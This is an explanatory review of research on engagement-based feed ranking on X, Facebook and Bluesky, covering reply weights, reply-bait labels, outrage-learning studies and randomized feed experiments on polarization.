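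Republican accounts wrote far more cross-party replies than Democratic accounts did. They wrote 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, or 66% of the replies those posts received. Democratic accounts wrote 205,607 replies to Republican posts, or 29% of the replies those posts received. By the same figures, about 65% of Republicans' replies to posts with a party leaning went to the other party's posts, compared with 44% of Democrats'. This counts against the idea that Democrats are especially inclined to answer content they oppose, though the two studies measured different things, since a post can offend someone's values without coming from the other party. The sample also contained more replies to Democratic posts than to Republican ones.

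Replies across party lines were also ruder. Under Republican posts, the median toxicity score was 0.263 for Democrats' replies and 0.164 for Republicans'. Under Democratic posts, it was 0.237 for Republicans' replies and 0.156 for Democrats'. Singh and colleagues call these differences small. Most replies of every kind scored low, so a reply to an opponent is only weak evidence of abuse. A ranking that treated every cross-party reply as hostile would penalize much ordinary disagreement.

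They could not tell whether people had gone looking for opponents or whether X's ranking had put opponents in front of them.

### A bonus for friends' posts

*X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X began boosting people's replies in their friends' comment sections. A month later, after the study by Epstein and colleagues appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, described a change to the feed itself. He wrote that the part of the model that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts written to make people angry), and that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said X had therefore given this predictor "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post" (quoted in 404 Media), which had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

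Bier's admission is better evidence for the loop than the correlations, because X can see how angry replies change its predictions and outside researchers can't. But his figure for the boost doesn't match the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other. The total of 20 is four times the normal weight, while a fifteenfold boost would have made it 75. Bier may have confused adding 15 with multiplying by 15, or X may have changed the setting between July and August.

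The bonus applies only to original posts. If Post A came from someone who follows the cyclist and whom she follows back, it would score

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

and would easily beat the 0.16 of a stranger's jibe, even before the discount for strangers. The stranger's post keeps the same points as before, but about 35 posts make up each batch of the feed, so friends' posts can push it out.

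The bonus still applies to angry replies as well as friendly ones. If a friend had written Post B, it would score 0.61, more than twice as much as the friend's announcement about the footpath. X is in effect assuming that friends mostly answer each other kindly, which is reasonable for people who use the site to keep up with acquaintances. But the bonus does little for people who mainly follow journalists, officials or experts who don't follow them back, and these users may see the most political argument.

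X has published no data to support the claim of a tenfold fall, nor a definition of ragebait that would let others check it. The claim is the company's own, made by a former executive in response to bad publicity. A reporter who covered the exchange in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) wrote, "My feed suggests otherwise", but one reporter's feed isn't much evidence either. Epstein and colleagues and Morosini and colleagues both used data from 2024, so neither study can show whether the fix worked.

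X has also kept adjusting the weights. By early December 2026, it had raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" in four steps, from 43.2 to 55.72, and had raised the weight for a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of 86.4 likes to 78.7, but rose relative to a reply between mutual follows, which still earned 20. These changes are mixed evidence of a growing effort to respect what readers reject.

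### Labels that remove credit for reply bait

The friend bonus doesn't stop authors from writing posts just to get replies, and those who earn a share of X's revenue have an extra reason to do so. On November 19, 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Its Grok language model assigns them to posts from accounts of any size. The labels had no effect at first. Since a release in early December, X has looked up the labels of the 200 leading candidate posts each time it builds a feed.

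X describes the reply label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Similar labels remove the credit for shares and clicks, and a post labeled for pushing replies also gets the click label. If the footpath announcement ended with "Tell me your favorite walk!" and received the reply label, its score from a mutual follow would drop from 0.25 to 0.05.

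The penalty is probably already active, since X would have little reason to fetch labels for 200 posts per feed and then ignore them. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, because the last switch, inside the ranking step, is missing from the public code.

Even if it is active, the label covers only part of the problem. It applies to posts that push for replies, but the jibe at cyclists gets its replies by being insulting. X has a separate label for insults aimed at people, and keeps posts with that label out of the For You feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author. A sneer at a whole group might escape both labels. The label for posts that push for replies could also be applied to useful requests for criticism. An author who posts a calculation and writes "please tell me if I have this wrong" is asking for the replies most likely to help other readers. X has published no error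 rates for the labels, so it is unknown whether Grok can distinguish this request from bait.

Other labels apply to the replies themselves. One, for "fast reply spam", lasts 30 days and limits a reply sent within seconds to a stranger who hadn't mentioned the person replying. Since November 24 X has exempted people who answer a post that mentions them, and in December it also exempted people who answer a reply to them. Large accounts were already exempt. These changes protect conversations already under way, but they do less for a knowledgeable stranger with a small account who sees a false figure and immediately posts the right one.

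X has written another rule but hasn't switched it on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity" in its code. The rule might catch a lot of outrage, but a warning about contaminated baby food would probably also get many reposts and few likes.

### How far outsiders can check the code

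The August release made X's public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems, including the ranker. A settings page called "Under the Hood" lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file listing the labels X has put on their account or posts. An author could check the file for a reply-bait label, but couldn't learn from it how many readers they lost because of the label.

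Before the August release, Morosini and colleagues objected that nobody could verify published code without the trained model, the live data and the surrounding infrastructure. The release included a ranking model and the weights, which resolved part of this objection, but it doesn't prove that the live feed runs on the same settings. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on July 15 to publish the rest of the code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check it against the running system (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)).

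Even a successful check of that kind would only confirm the rules. To learn whether people now see fewer provocations, researchers would have to repeat the 2024 measurements on the current feed, preferably with accounts that have mutual follows and can reply.

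## How authors adapt when engagement is rewarded

Ranking can change what people write as well as what they see. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had posted harsher material after its ranking gave more weight to comments, but they had an interest in blaming the company. Researchers have looked for the same change in ordinary users' posting histories, which don't depend on self-reports.

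### Learning outrage from likes

The best-known study, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half were politically engaged users who had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The other half were less political and had tweeted about a passenger dragged off an overbooked United Airlines plane.

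Brady and colleagues counted a tweet as moral outrage if its author was reacting to a perceived moral violation, felt an emotion such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets from five public controversies, and it labeled tweets about as reliably as expert human annotators. The classifier detected more than negative sentiment, since its labels overlapped only weakly with those of a negative-sentiment classifier.

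They then tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the next day the user tweeted, and found a small increase. When feedback on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the expected number of outraged tweets on that next day rose by 2–3%. The estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets, so it doesn't just show that praised people tweet more. The result also held when the model accounted for events on particular days, such as a long-running scandal that could increase both the likes on one day and the outrage on the next.

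Two further results fit the idea that people were learning. Feedback had less effect on users with longer histories on Twitter, who may have done most of their learning already. And outrage rose more when the previous day's feedback had beaten the user's average for the past week, which is how learning from rewards usually works. (A disappointing day reduced outrage among the political users but had no clear effect on the others.)

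Observational data can't rule out every other explanation, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with a total of 240 participants, on a simulated Twitter. Positive feedback for outrage again made people more likely to express it. People also took cues from those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, responded less to likes and shares, perhaps because they could see what was normal without learning it by trial and error.

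The study measured the effect of interactions that express approval. It doesn't show what happens when an author gets two hundred angry replies, the case that matters most for a feed that rewards replies.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) found that rewards also affect how often people post. Models of reward learning, first developed to explain animal behavior, fit four large online datasets. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting again.

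### Later tests with hate speech

Later studies have had more mixed results. Several tested the theory that people post hate mainly to win approval from like-minded readers, rather than to hurt their targets. Markowitz and Taylor (2025) review this work in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*. On X, people posted more hate after their anti-Muslim and anti-Jewish posts received likes. Among US politicians, uncivil tweets earned more likes than civil ones, and the politicians became more uncivil after their incivility was rewarded this way. But on Gab, a lightly moderated network, likes on hateful posts predicted neither a more toxic next post nor more toxicity over the following three months.

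Markowitz and Taylor's test used 110 million messages from Parler, a network that barely moderated hate speech and was popular with American conservatives. When a hateful post received more upvotes, its author's next post was less likely to be hateful, but their posts over the following week were more likely to be. The increase may have been delayed because people often post again before they have seen the upvotes, but that would not explain why the next post was less likely to be hateful.

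Parler also allowed downvotes on comments, but not on posts. Upvotes on hateful comments predicted more toxicity over the next week and month, and downvotes weakened that link. This is modest evidence that visible disapproval can reduce the influence of approval on authors, and it is only a correlation from one unusual site.

Together, these studies make it likely that some authors learn to be more hostile from the approval they receive. But the effect is small where researchers have measured it well, and it doesn't appear everywhere.

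### How likes alone can favor extreme posts

A feed could come to favor extreme posts because of which users give likes, even if no author ever changed. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this process mathematically. The model has no hostile replies, and only clicks and endorsements add to a post's score.

In the model, people want to learn some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's initial beliefs and the claims in news items both follow a bell curve centered on the truth, so most people and most items are roughly right. Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on. Most prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the ranking.

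After clicking, a person may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it. People do this only if the item is close to their own view, and those with extreme views are likelier to highlight at all. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that someone is the kind of person who highlights is

$$p(z) = 1 - e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $z$ is the person's distance from the middle, in standard deviations. The table multiplies this by the relative number of people at each distance.

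| Distance from the middle | Chance of being a highlighter | People, relative to the middle | Highlighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The product is highest about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean on either side, so items there gain the most. Items at the far fringe gain less because too few people like them.

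The platform then ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a click followed by a highlight adds $1 + \eta$, so $\eta$ is the weight on highlights. Suppose that a moderate article and a partisan one each get 1,000 clicks, but 20 readers highlight the moderate article and 100 highlight the partisan one. If $\eta$ is 0, they tie. If $\eta$ is 5, the partisan article leads by 1,500 points to 1,100, and if $\eta$ is 100, it leads by 11,000 to 3,000. It moves up the list, where moderate readers also see it and click on it, and those clicks keep it there. In the long run, the share of clicks going to items at position $y$ is proportional to

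$$(1 + \eta\,\mu(y))\, f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is how common such items are and $\mu(y)$ is how many highlights they attract per click. If $\eta$ is small, people mostly read what is common, which is close to the truth. As it grows, they increasingly read what attracts highlights.

In the simulations, raising the weight $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the left and the right read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total clicks and highlights also rose, so a platform that wants activity has a reason to choose a high weight. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a high weight less profitable. But the tax would apply equally to likes for careful corrections and likes for slurs, unless regulators could tell them apart.

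### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends above all on people with extreme views highlighting more than others. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, the result reverses. Most people are near the truth and highlight accurate items, so a higher weight reduces both misinformation and polarization. Germano and colleagues think this may describe restaurant reviews or film recommendations. For politics, they cite data on more than 10 million Facebook users, in which people at the ideological extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political news but not of the sports and entertainment. The same weight could therefore do harm in one part of a feed and good in another.

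The model also places the truth in the middle of public opinion, so extreme items are always inaccurate, and crowding out the middle crowds out the truth. This assumption is reasonable for some disputes, but it would not fit a town where most residents wrongly trust a contaminated well and a few have read the test results. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change if the truth lies far from the point that divides the two sides.

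To solve the model, they also assume that an item's average rank falls linearly as its expected popularity rises, an approximation their simulations support. A more important limit is that authors in the model don't respond to anything. The supply of items stays fixed and balanced, so the model shows what authors would gain by being more extreme, but not whether they would become so.

### Tests of the model

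Personalization adds to the effect. In an extension of the model, the platform builds separate rankings for the left and the right and gives less weight in each to reactions from the other side. This raises activity and polarization but has little effect on accuracy, because people mostly swap errors from the other side for errors from their own.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this with hundreds of recruits in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They first measured how people used a ranked list of news. In line with the model's assumptions, an article's position affected whether people chose it, people preferred articles on their own side, and those with extreme views highlighted articles more. In a second experiment, each participant's choices changed the list that later participants saw. One version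 ignored highlights and showed everyone the same ranking, while the other rewarded highlights strongly and fully personalized the ranking. The second version led people to choose more extreme and more polarized news.

This is good evidence that the loop can happen with real people, because the researchers controlled the ranking. But the experiment changed highlights and personalization together, so only the simulations separate their effects. It also measured people's clicks but not their resulting beliefs.

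Germano and colleagues looked for changes in belief after Facebook's 2018 update, which they treat as a large increase in $\eta$. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the update. The internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate center, from an overall starting level of 36%. Their affective polarization rose by 0.067, or about 0.12 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 0.57). The figure in the article's text is 0.9, which doesn't match its table. In the United States, Facebook users became about 7 points more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, though the rise was 4.4 points in one version of the analysis.

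These results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence for it than the experiment. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues relied on general internet use as a proxy. Italy also held an election in March 2018. The result held when they dropped the months before the vote, but people who follow politics online may still have reacted differently to the campaign and its aftermath for reasons unrelated to Facebook's formula.

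### Which accounts Twitter's ranking favored

An author can learn what is rewarded by looking at who is doing well. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an author would have seen on Twitter in February 2023. They reanalyzed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, but compared accounts instead of individual tweets. To balance the sample, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. For each account, they counted how many of these 376 people saw it in the time-ordered feed and how many in the ranked feed.

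Musk's account went from 94 people to 179. Most of the other accounts with big gains belonged to influencers and provocateurs, such as the right-wing commentator Jack Posobiec, who gained 32. Those that lost people included the satirical site The Onion (down 43), the Associated Press (down 40) and the New York Times (down 33).

Right-leaning accounts gained more reach overall than left-leaning ones. To find out why, Efstratiou and colleagues compared 2,667 accounts on several traits at once. Accounts that posted more "agitating" tweets, which stirred up conflict, gained reach, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. Once the researchers accounted for these and other traits, leaning right no longer made a difference. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for a left-leaning account, and Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning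 accounts, compared with about 48 expected by chance.

This suggests that the ranking rewarded conduct more than opinions, but it doesn't rule out political bias, since left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones after all the adjustments. The traits explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts, and because nobody assigned accounts to behave in particular ways, the analysis can't establish what caused the gains.

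The study measured agitation by using a language model to label whether each tweet was "stirring up conflict", and a blunt but accurate correction could easily qualify. The result therefore can't show whether useful criticism gained reach along with the provocation. Accounts that often linked to outside pages lost reach, which is discouraging because a critic who wants to show readers the evidence usually has to link to it.

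### Paying for reactions

Provocative posts already reached more people in those feeds, which date from before Twitter shared advertising revenue with authors. Payments began in July 2023. Authors with a large audience and a paid subscription received a share of the revenue from advertisements shown to other subscribers among the replies to their posts. An author therefore earned more when more subscribers opened the replies, whether to read a good discussion or to watch a fight.

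In October 2023 Musk announced that posts corrected through Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, would earn nothing. This was an unusual case of a platform making criticism cost the author money. But the rule applied only to posts with a published note, and an author could still keep the followers that a false post brought in.

In late 2024 X stopped tying payments to advertisements among the replies and began paying authors according to engagement from its subscribers. Subscribers' likes could now earn an author money, not just visits to the replies, which reduced the reward for starting arguments. Authors still had a reason to seek reactions by any means. Copying a successful post takes less effort than writing a new one, and asking an empty question takes even less. X now uses reply-bait labels to target such questions.

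Any scheme that pays for reactions also gives people a reason to fake them. In the model of Germano and colleagues, if a like counts $\eta = 100$ times as much as a click, one fake account that clicks on an item and likes it adds as many points as 101 genuine readers who only click. The fake reaction then moves the item up the ranking, where real readers add their own. Paying only for subscribers' reactions makes it more expensive to earn money from fake reactions, because each fake account needs a paid subscription. But free accounts can still be used to manipulate the ranking if their reactions count there.

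It is hard to say how much of the provocation on X is due to these payments, because the company's ranking, moderation and ownership all changed in the same period, and authors were already competing for attention. Money probably matters most to people who wouldn't post without it, such as someone running a dozen accounts that repost other people's jokes.

### Does ranking change the supply?

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has focused too much on whether ranked feeds change their readers. Ranking also rewards some messages, so authors learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes what is available to read. If so, ranking could do serious harm even if an experiment found that changing people's feeds barely affects their opinions, because everyone in the experiment is drawing on the same altered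 supply. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further in his newsletter, *Never Met a Science*, and suggests that the audience's effect on producers is by far social media's largest effect.

The supply of outraged posts could change even if no author learned anything. Suppose 100 of a community's 1,000 authors write outraged posts. They get plenty of attention, and only 2% of them quit each month, compared with 5% of the others. After two years, about 62 outraged authors and 263 others remain, raising the outraged share from 10% to 19%. A study like that of Brady and colleagues, which follows the same people from one day to the next, would not detect this change. The small effects it found could therefore understate how much the supply changes.

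The evidence for Clementson's argument is uneven. Several studies measured the rewards, and all found that Twitter's ranked feed gave extra reach to divisive posts or to the accounts that wrote them. Decent evidence also shows that authors respond to likes and shares, though the response is small and the Gab and Parler results complicate it. But the studies of learning mostly measured reactions rather than reach, and people also got likes on time-ordered feeds, so these studies don't directly show that authors respond to ranking.

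The claim that individual authors' adaptations change the overall supply of posts is still mostly conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to compare what whole communities write under different ranking rules. Facebook's 2018 update came close to such a test, but Germano and colleagues used it to study survey respondents' opinions, not the content of posts. The most direct evidence about supply is the Polish party's estimate of how much more negative its own posts had become.

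## Engagement ranking tested against time-ordered feeds

Ranking's effect on individual readers is easier to test than its effect on the supply of posts. Researchers assign some users at random to a ranked feed and others to a time-ordered one, then compare the two groups' feeds, behavior and opinions. Three large tests ran between 2020 and 2024.

| Platform and year | Participants | Length | Feeds compared |
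|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 23,391 and 21,373 | Three months | Ranked and time-ordered |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Ranked and time-ordered |
| Bluesky, 2024 | 2,000 | Eight weeks | Ranked, time-ordered and a redesigned ranking |

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In the best known, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved some consenting users to a time-ordered feed from late September to late December. These users spent much less time on Meta's platforms. On Facebook, volunteers who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those moved to the time-ordered feed spent 37% more than that average.

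Users given time-ordered feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But surveys found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

Two companion experiments on Facebook each changed one part of the feed. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but their opinions did not detectably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users and reduced what some of them saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect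 on any of the eight attitudes they had planned to measure.

After the election, while the study was running, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranked feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in a letter to *Science* that these changes had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the comparison group. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation better than a time-ordered feed does, when the experiment had tested a version with stronger safeguards than usual. Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had already cautioned that the results might differ at another time or under a different algorithm.

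The objection most weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources. It matters less for the findings on attitudes, but it still limits what can be concluded from them. The experiment compared a time-ordered feed with the feed Facebook ran during a tense autumn. Switching from the 2018 feed, which gave comments far more weight, might have had a different effect.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

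The Meta experiment could only test removing ranking from people who already had it. On X, researchers could also test adding it, because users in 2023 could choose between a ranked and a time-ordered feed, and about a quarter of the participants in one study were already using the time-ordered one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it, all without X's cooperation. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned feed.

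The experiment therefore compares people who switched feeds with people who didn't, separately for the 1,206 who started on the time-ordered feed and the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | -0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
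| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. People who switched on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable.

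A small sample can't explain why switching off had no detectable effect, because that comparison had three times as many people as the one for switching on. If switching off had undone the whole effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. Using a browser extension, they recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. The ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the time-ordered feed. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Some people who switched the algorithm on then followed accounts they had seen there. They became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative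 activists, but their likelihood of following liberal accounts and news outlets didn't change.

People keep those follows after they turn the algorithm off. The researchers checked what participants' time-ordered feeds would have contained at the end of the study. Among people who started on the time-ordered feed, those who then spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their time-ordered feeds than those who never switched.

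Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranked feed shows her posts from ten activists who each post ten times a day. She follows them and later returns to the time-ordered feed. The activists are now 9% of the accounts she follows but write half of the posts in her feed, even though no algorithm is ranking them.

This account fits the data, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The extension data at the end came from only 599 people, and the lists of followed accounts from 2,387. People who had chosen the time-ordered feed before the study may also react differently to the same posts than others do. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits left the results much the same, but it can't remove other differences, such as how much someone likes to control what they read.

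The shift to the right was also observed only on X in the summer of 2023. It seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to test this properly. The result is stronger evidence that a ranked feed can change opinions than that ranked feeds push them in any particular direction.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

The researchers who studied Facebook and X had to use each company's existing ranking. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, lets anyone build a feed, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues built their own for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

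The engagement feed took the posts with the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to what the participant had liked. The redesigned feed began the same way but changed the scores of political posts. A post lost points if it was likely to be toxic or if its author had posted more than five times in a day, which put the author in roughly the most active 1%. A post gained points if a classifier judged it constructive, meaning it made specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect.

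The adjustment could be quite gentle. In a pilot that left out the penalty for prolific authors, the score was

$$\frac{0.965\,P(\text{toxic}) + 1.02\,P(\text{constructive})}{P(\text{toxic}) + P(\text{constructive})} \times \ln(\text{likes})$$

With these weights, a post that was certainly toxic and not at all constructive needed 130 likes to tie with a purely constructive post that had 100. Among the top 250 posts, 4.3% were toxic under plain engagement ranking and 2.8% under the adjusted formula, a difference of about four posts. Of all Bluesky posts in the sample, 2.9% were toxic.

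The third feed sampled posts from across Bluesky, not just from followed accounts, and showed the newest first. Unsurprisingly, its content closely matched what people on Bluesky were posting. The sampling also means that this study's amplification figures have a different baseline from those for X.

### What the engagement feed amplified

The engagement feed showed more moral outrage and more politics than the time-ordered one, and the gap widened after the election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more of these posts before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, reports 57.3% more political posts after the election. The two post-election figures would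 be compatible if the higher one mainly describes outrage.

According to the study's supplement, the toxic share peaked at 15.8% among posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, which were chosen for their popularity across Bluesky, and at 10.0% among posts from accounts they did follow. The difference supports one explanation for the extra toxicity that Morosini and colleagues' automated accounts received on X, which is that the ranked feed there also included strangers' posts.

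New users, as well as the election, may have contributed to the later increase. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold around the time of the study as people left X. In a separate sample, users who had joined since September 2024 wrote posts with somewhat more outrage, but no more toxicity, than earlier members did.

The redesigned feed reduced toxic posts, outrage and political content compared with the engagement feed. Some of the reduction was built in because the formula penalized toxic posts directly, although Kellogg Insight describes it as the result of reducing the visibility of a few loud accounts without judging content. One of the study's reviewers raised the built-in effect before the experiment began. Brady, Doyle and colleagues replied that moral and emotional posts are not necessarily toxic, so the formula did not guarantee a fall in those.

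The redesigned feed also showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula was supposed to favor them. The supplement gives two reasons. First, about 10% of the posts that the classifier called constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking boosts. One called for an investigation into how Florida officials were using emergency resources and said that treating people as logistical problems was "morally disturbing". Second, the new formula demoted prolific posters, who wrote more toxic posts than other people but also more constructive ones. A rule that demotes angry posts or frequent posters will therefore also demote some well-argued objections.

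### Misjudged norms

Each week, participants estimated how acceptable other Bluesky users found toxic political posts, on a scale from -50 to 50. Brady, Doyle and colleagues compared these estimates with what participants themselves considered acceptable. They had predicted that the engagement feed, by showing more toxic posts, would make toxicity seem more acceptable than it was.

The engagement feed made toxicity seem less acceptable. Before the election, people on that feed estimated other people's tolerance of toxicity about 5 points lower than people on the time-ordered feed did. (Northwestern's summary quotes Brady describing the error the other way round, but the supplement's figures are clear.) In one version of the analysis, the time-ordered group overestimated tolerance by about 2 points and the engagement group underestimated it by about 3, so the engagement group's error was in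 the opposite direction but hardly larger. The group on the redesigned feed was almost exactly right.

Brady's suggested explanation, reported by Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts often attract visible pushback, which leads readers to conclude that the community disapproves. The study didn't test this. If it is right, critical replies to a hostile post do some good by showing other readers what the community finds unacceptable, even though they also help the post spread.

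Participants were much worse at estimating how common toxic posts were. Kellogg Insight gives the true share as 6%, and before the election the time-ordered group overestimated it by about 33 percentage points. The engagement group's guesses were about 4 points lower, and so slightly more accurate, although its members saw more toxic posts. Eight weeks of a different feed barely changed people's impression of how common toxic posts are.

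The engagement feed made people think their own political side disliked the other side more, especially after the election. People's own positions on six issues, including abortion and gun control, became no more or less extreme. The average difference between the engagement and time-ordered feeds was under half a point on a 100-point scale.

### Enjoyment and reactions

After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, and they logged in about as often. Brady, Doyle and colleagues take this as a sign that platforms can reduce toxic content without losing activity. The logins are weak evidence for this, because every participant had instructions to log in twice a day, and a company would want to know what people do without being asked to come back.

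Hardly any participants liked, shared or answered hostile posts, whichever feed they had. This fits the general pattern that a small group writes most of the extreme content and supplies most of the reactions to it. Engagement ranking uses those reactions to promote the posts to the majority of users, who rarely react to them.

The study found no clear effect of the feed on how often people reacted to such content, but hostile posts drew so few reactions that it could have missed even large effects, such as a 50% increase. For most kinds of content, the data rule out only falls larger than about 50–70% and rises larger than about 100–175%.

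The study had other limitations. Of the 2,000 recruits, 1,834 ever opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed enough of the study to be included. The researchers filled in missing answers with the average for the participant's feed, which tends to make differences between feeds look more certain than they are. Dropouts were slightly more common on the time-ordered feed (21.8%) than on the engagement feed (19.7%) or the redesigned one (17.2%), though the difference could be due to chance. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically balanced platform.

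### Does "no change" mean "no harm"?

People have often cited the Meta experiments as evidence that ranking doesn't polarize people, reasoning that if people who left the ranked feed did not change, the feed was not affecting them. The X experiment shows that this inference can fail. People who left the ranked feed on X also kept the same views, but the experiment found a political effect among people who moved onto it. A researcher who had studied only those leaving the feed would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect.

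If a change lasts after its cause is gone, a test that only removes the cause won't detect it. For example, someone who learns a false rumor from a newspaper still believes it after canceling the subscription. The same test would also miss the effect on authors that Clementson describes, since both groups' feeds draw on the same supply of posts.

Three months is also probably too short for a survey to detect an effect on affective polarization. Even if ranked feeds had caused all of its growth, about 0.7 degrees a year, removing them for three months would prevent an increase of less than 0.2 degrees.

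These arguments can also explain away too much. Beckwith, writing for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, summarizes an experiment in which reordering hostile political posts on X changed people's feelings towards the other party within days. Yet neither switching X's ranked feed on nor switching it off changed affective polarization. Persistence can explain why opinions on Ukraine didn't go back, but not why partisan dislike didn't change.

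These experiments give reason to doubt that a few weeks of ordinary ranking makes most users dislike the other party much more. They don't show that ranking is harmless, because it can change which accounts people follow and what they think about current events, and none of the experiments could measure its effects on authors or its effects over several years.

Gauthier and colleagues note that people who gave up Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized. This fits their explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts along with the ranking, but leaving also removes everything else about Facebook.

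### Division without engagement ranking

Critics of ranking may also be blaming the wrong part of the system. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a simple social network in which language models played users based on American survey respondents. These users could post, repost and follow each other. Three familiar problems appeared. Users mostly followed others from their own party, a small elite received most of the attention, and partisan voices reached further than moderate ones.

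Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a time-ordered feed and a version of bridging. Most helped only a little. The time-ordered feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme voices a larger advantage.

The researchers blame a loop between reposting and following. A user reposts a post that provokes them, strangers see it, and a few follow the post's author. The author's next post starts with a bigger audience and gets more reposts. Removing the ranking leaves this loop in place. The X experiment gives the idea some support from real people, because earlier exposure also affected their later feeds through the accounts they followed.

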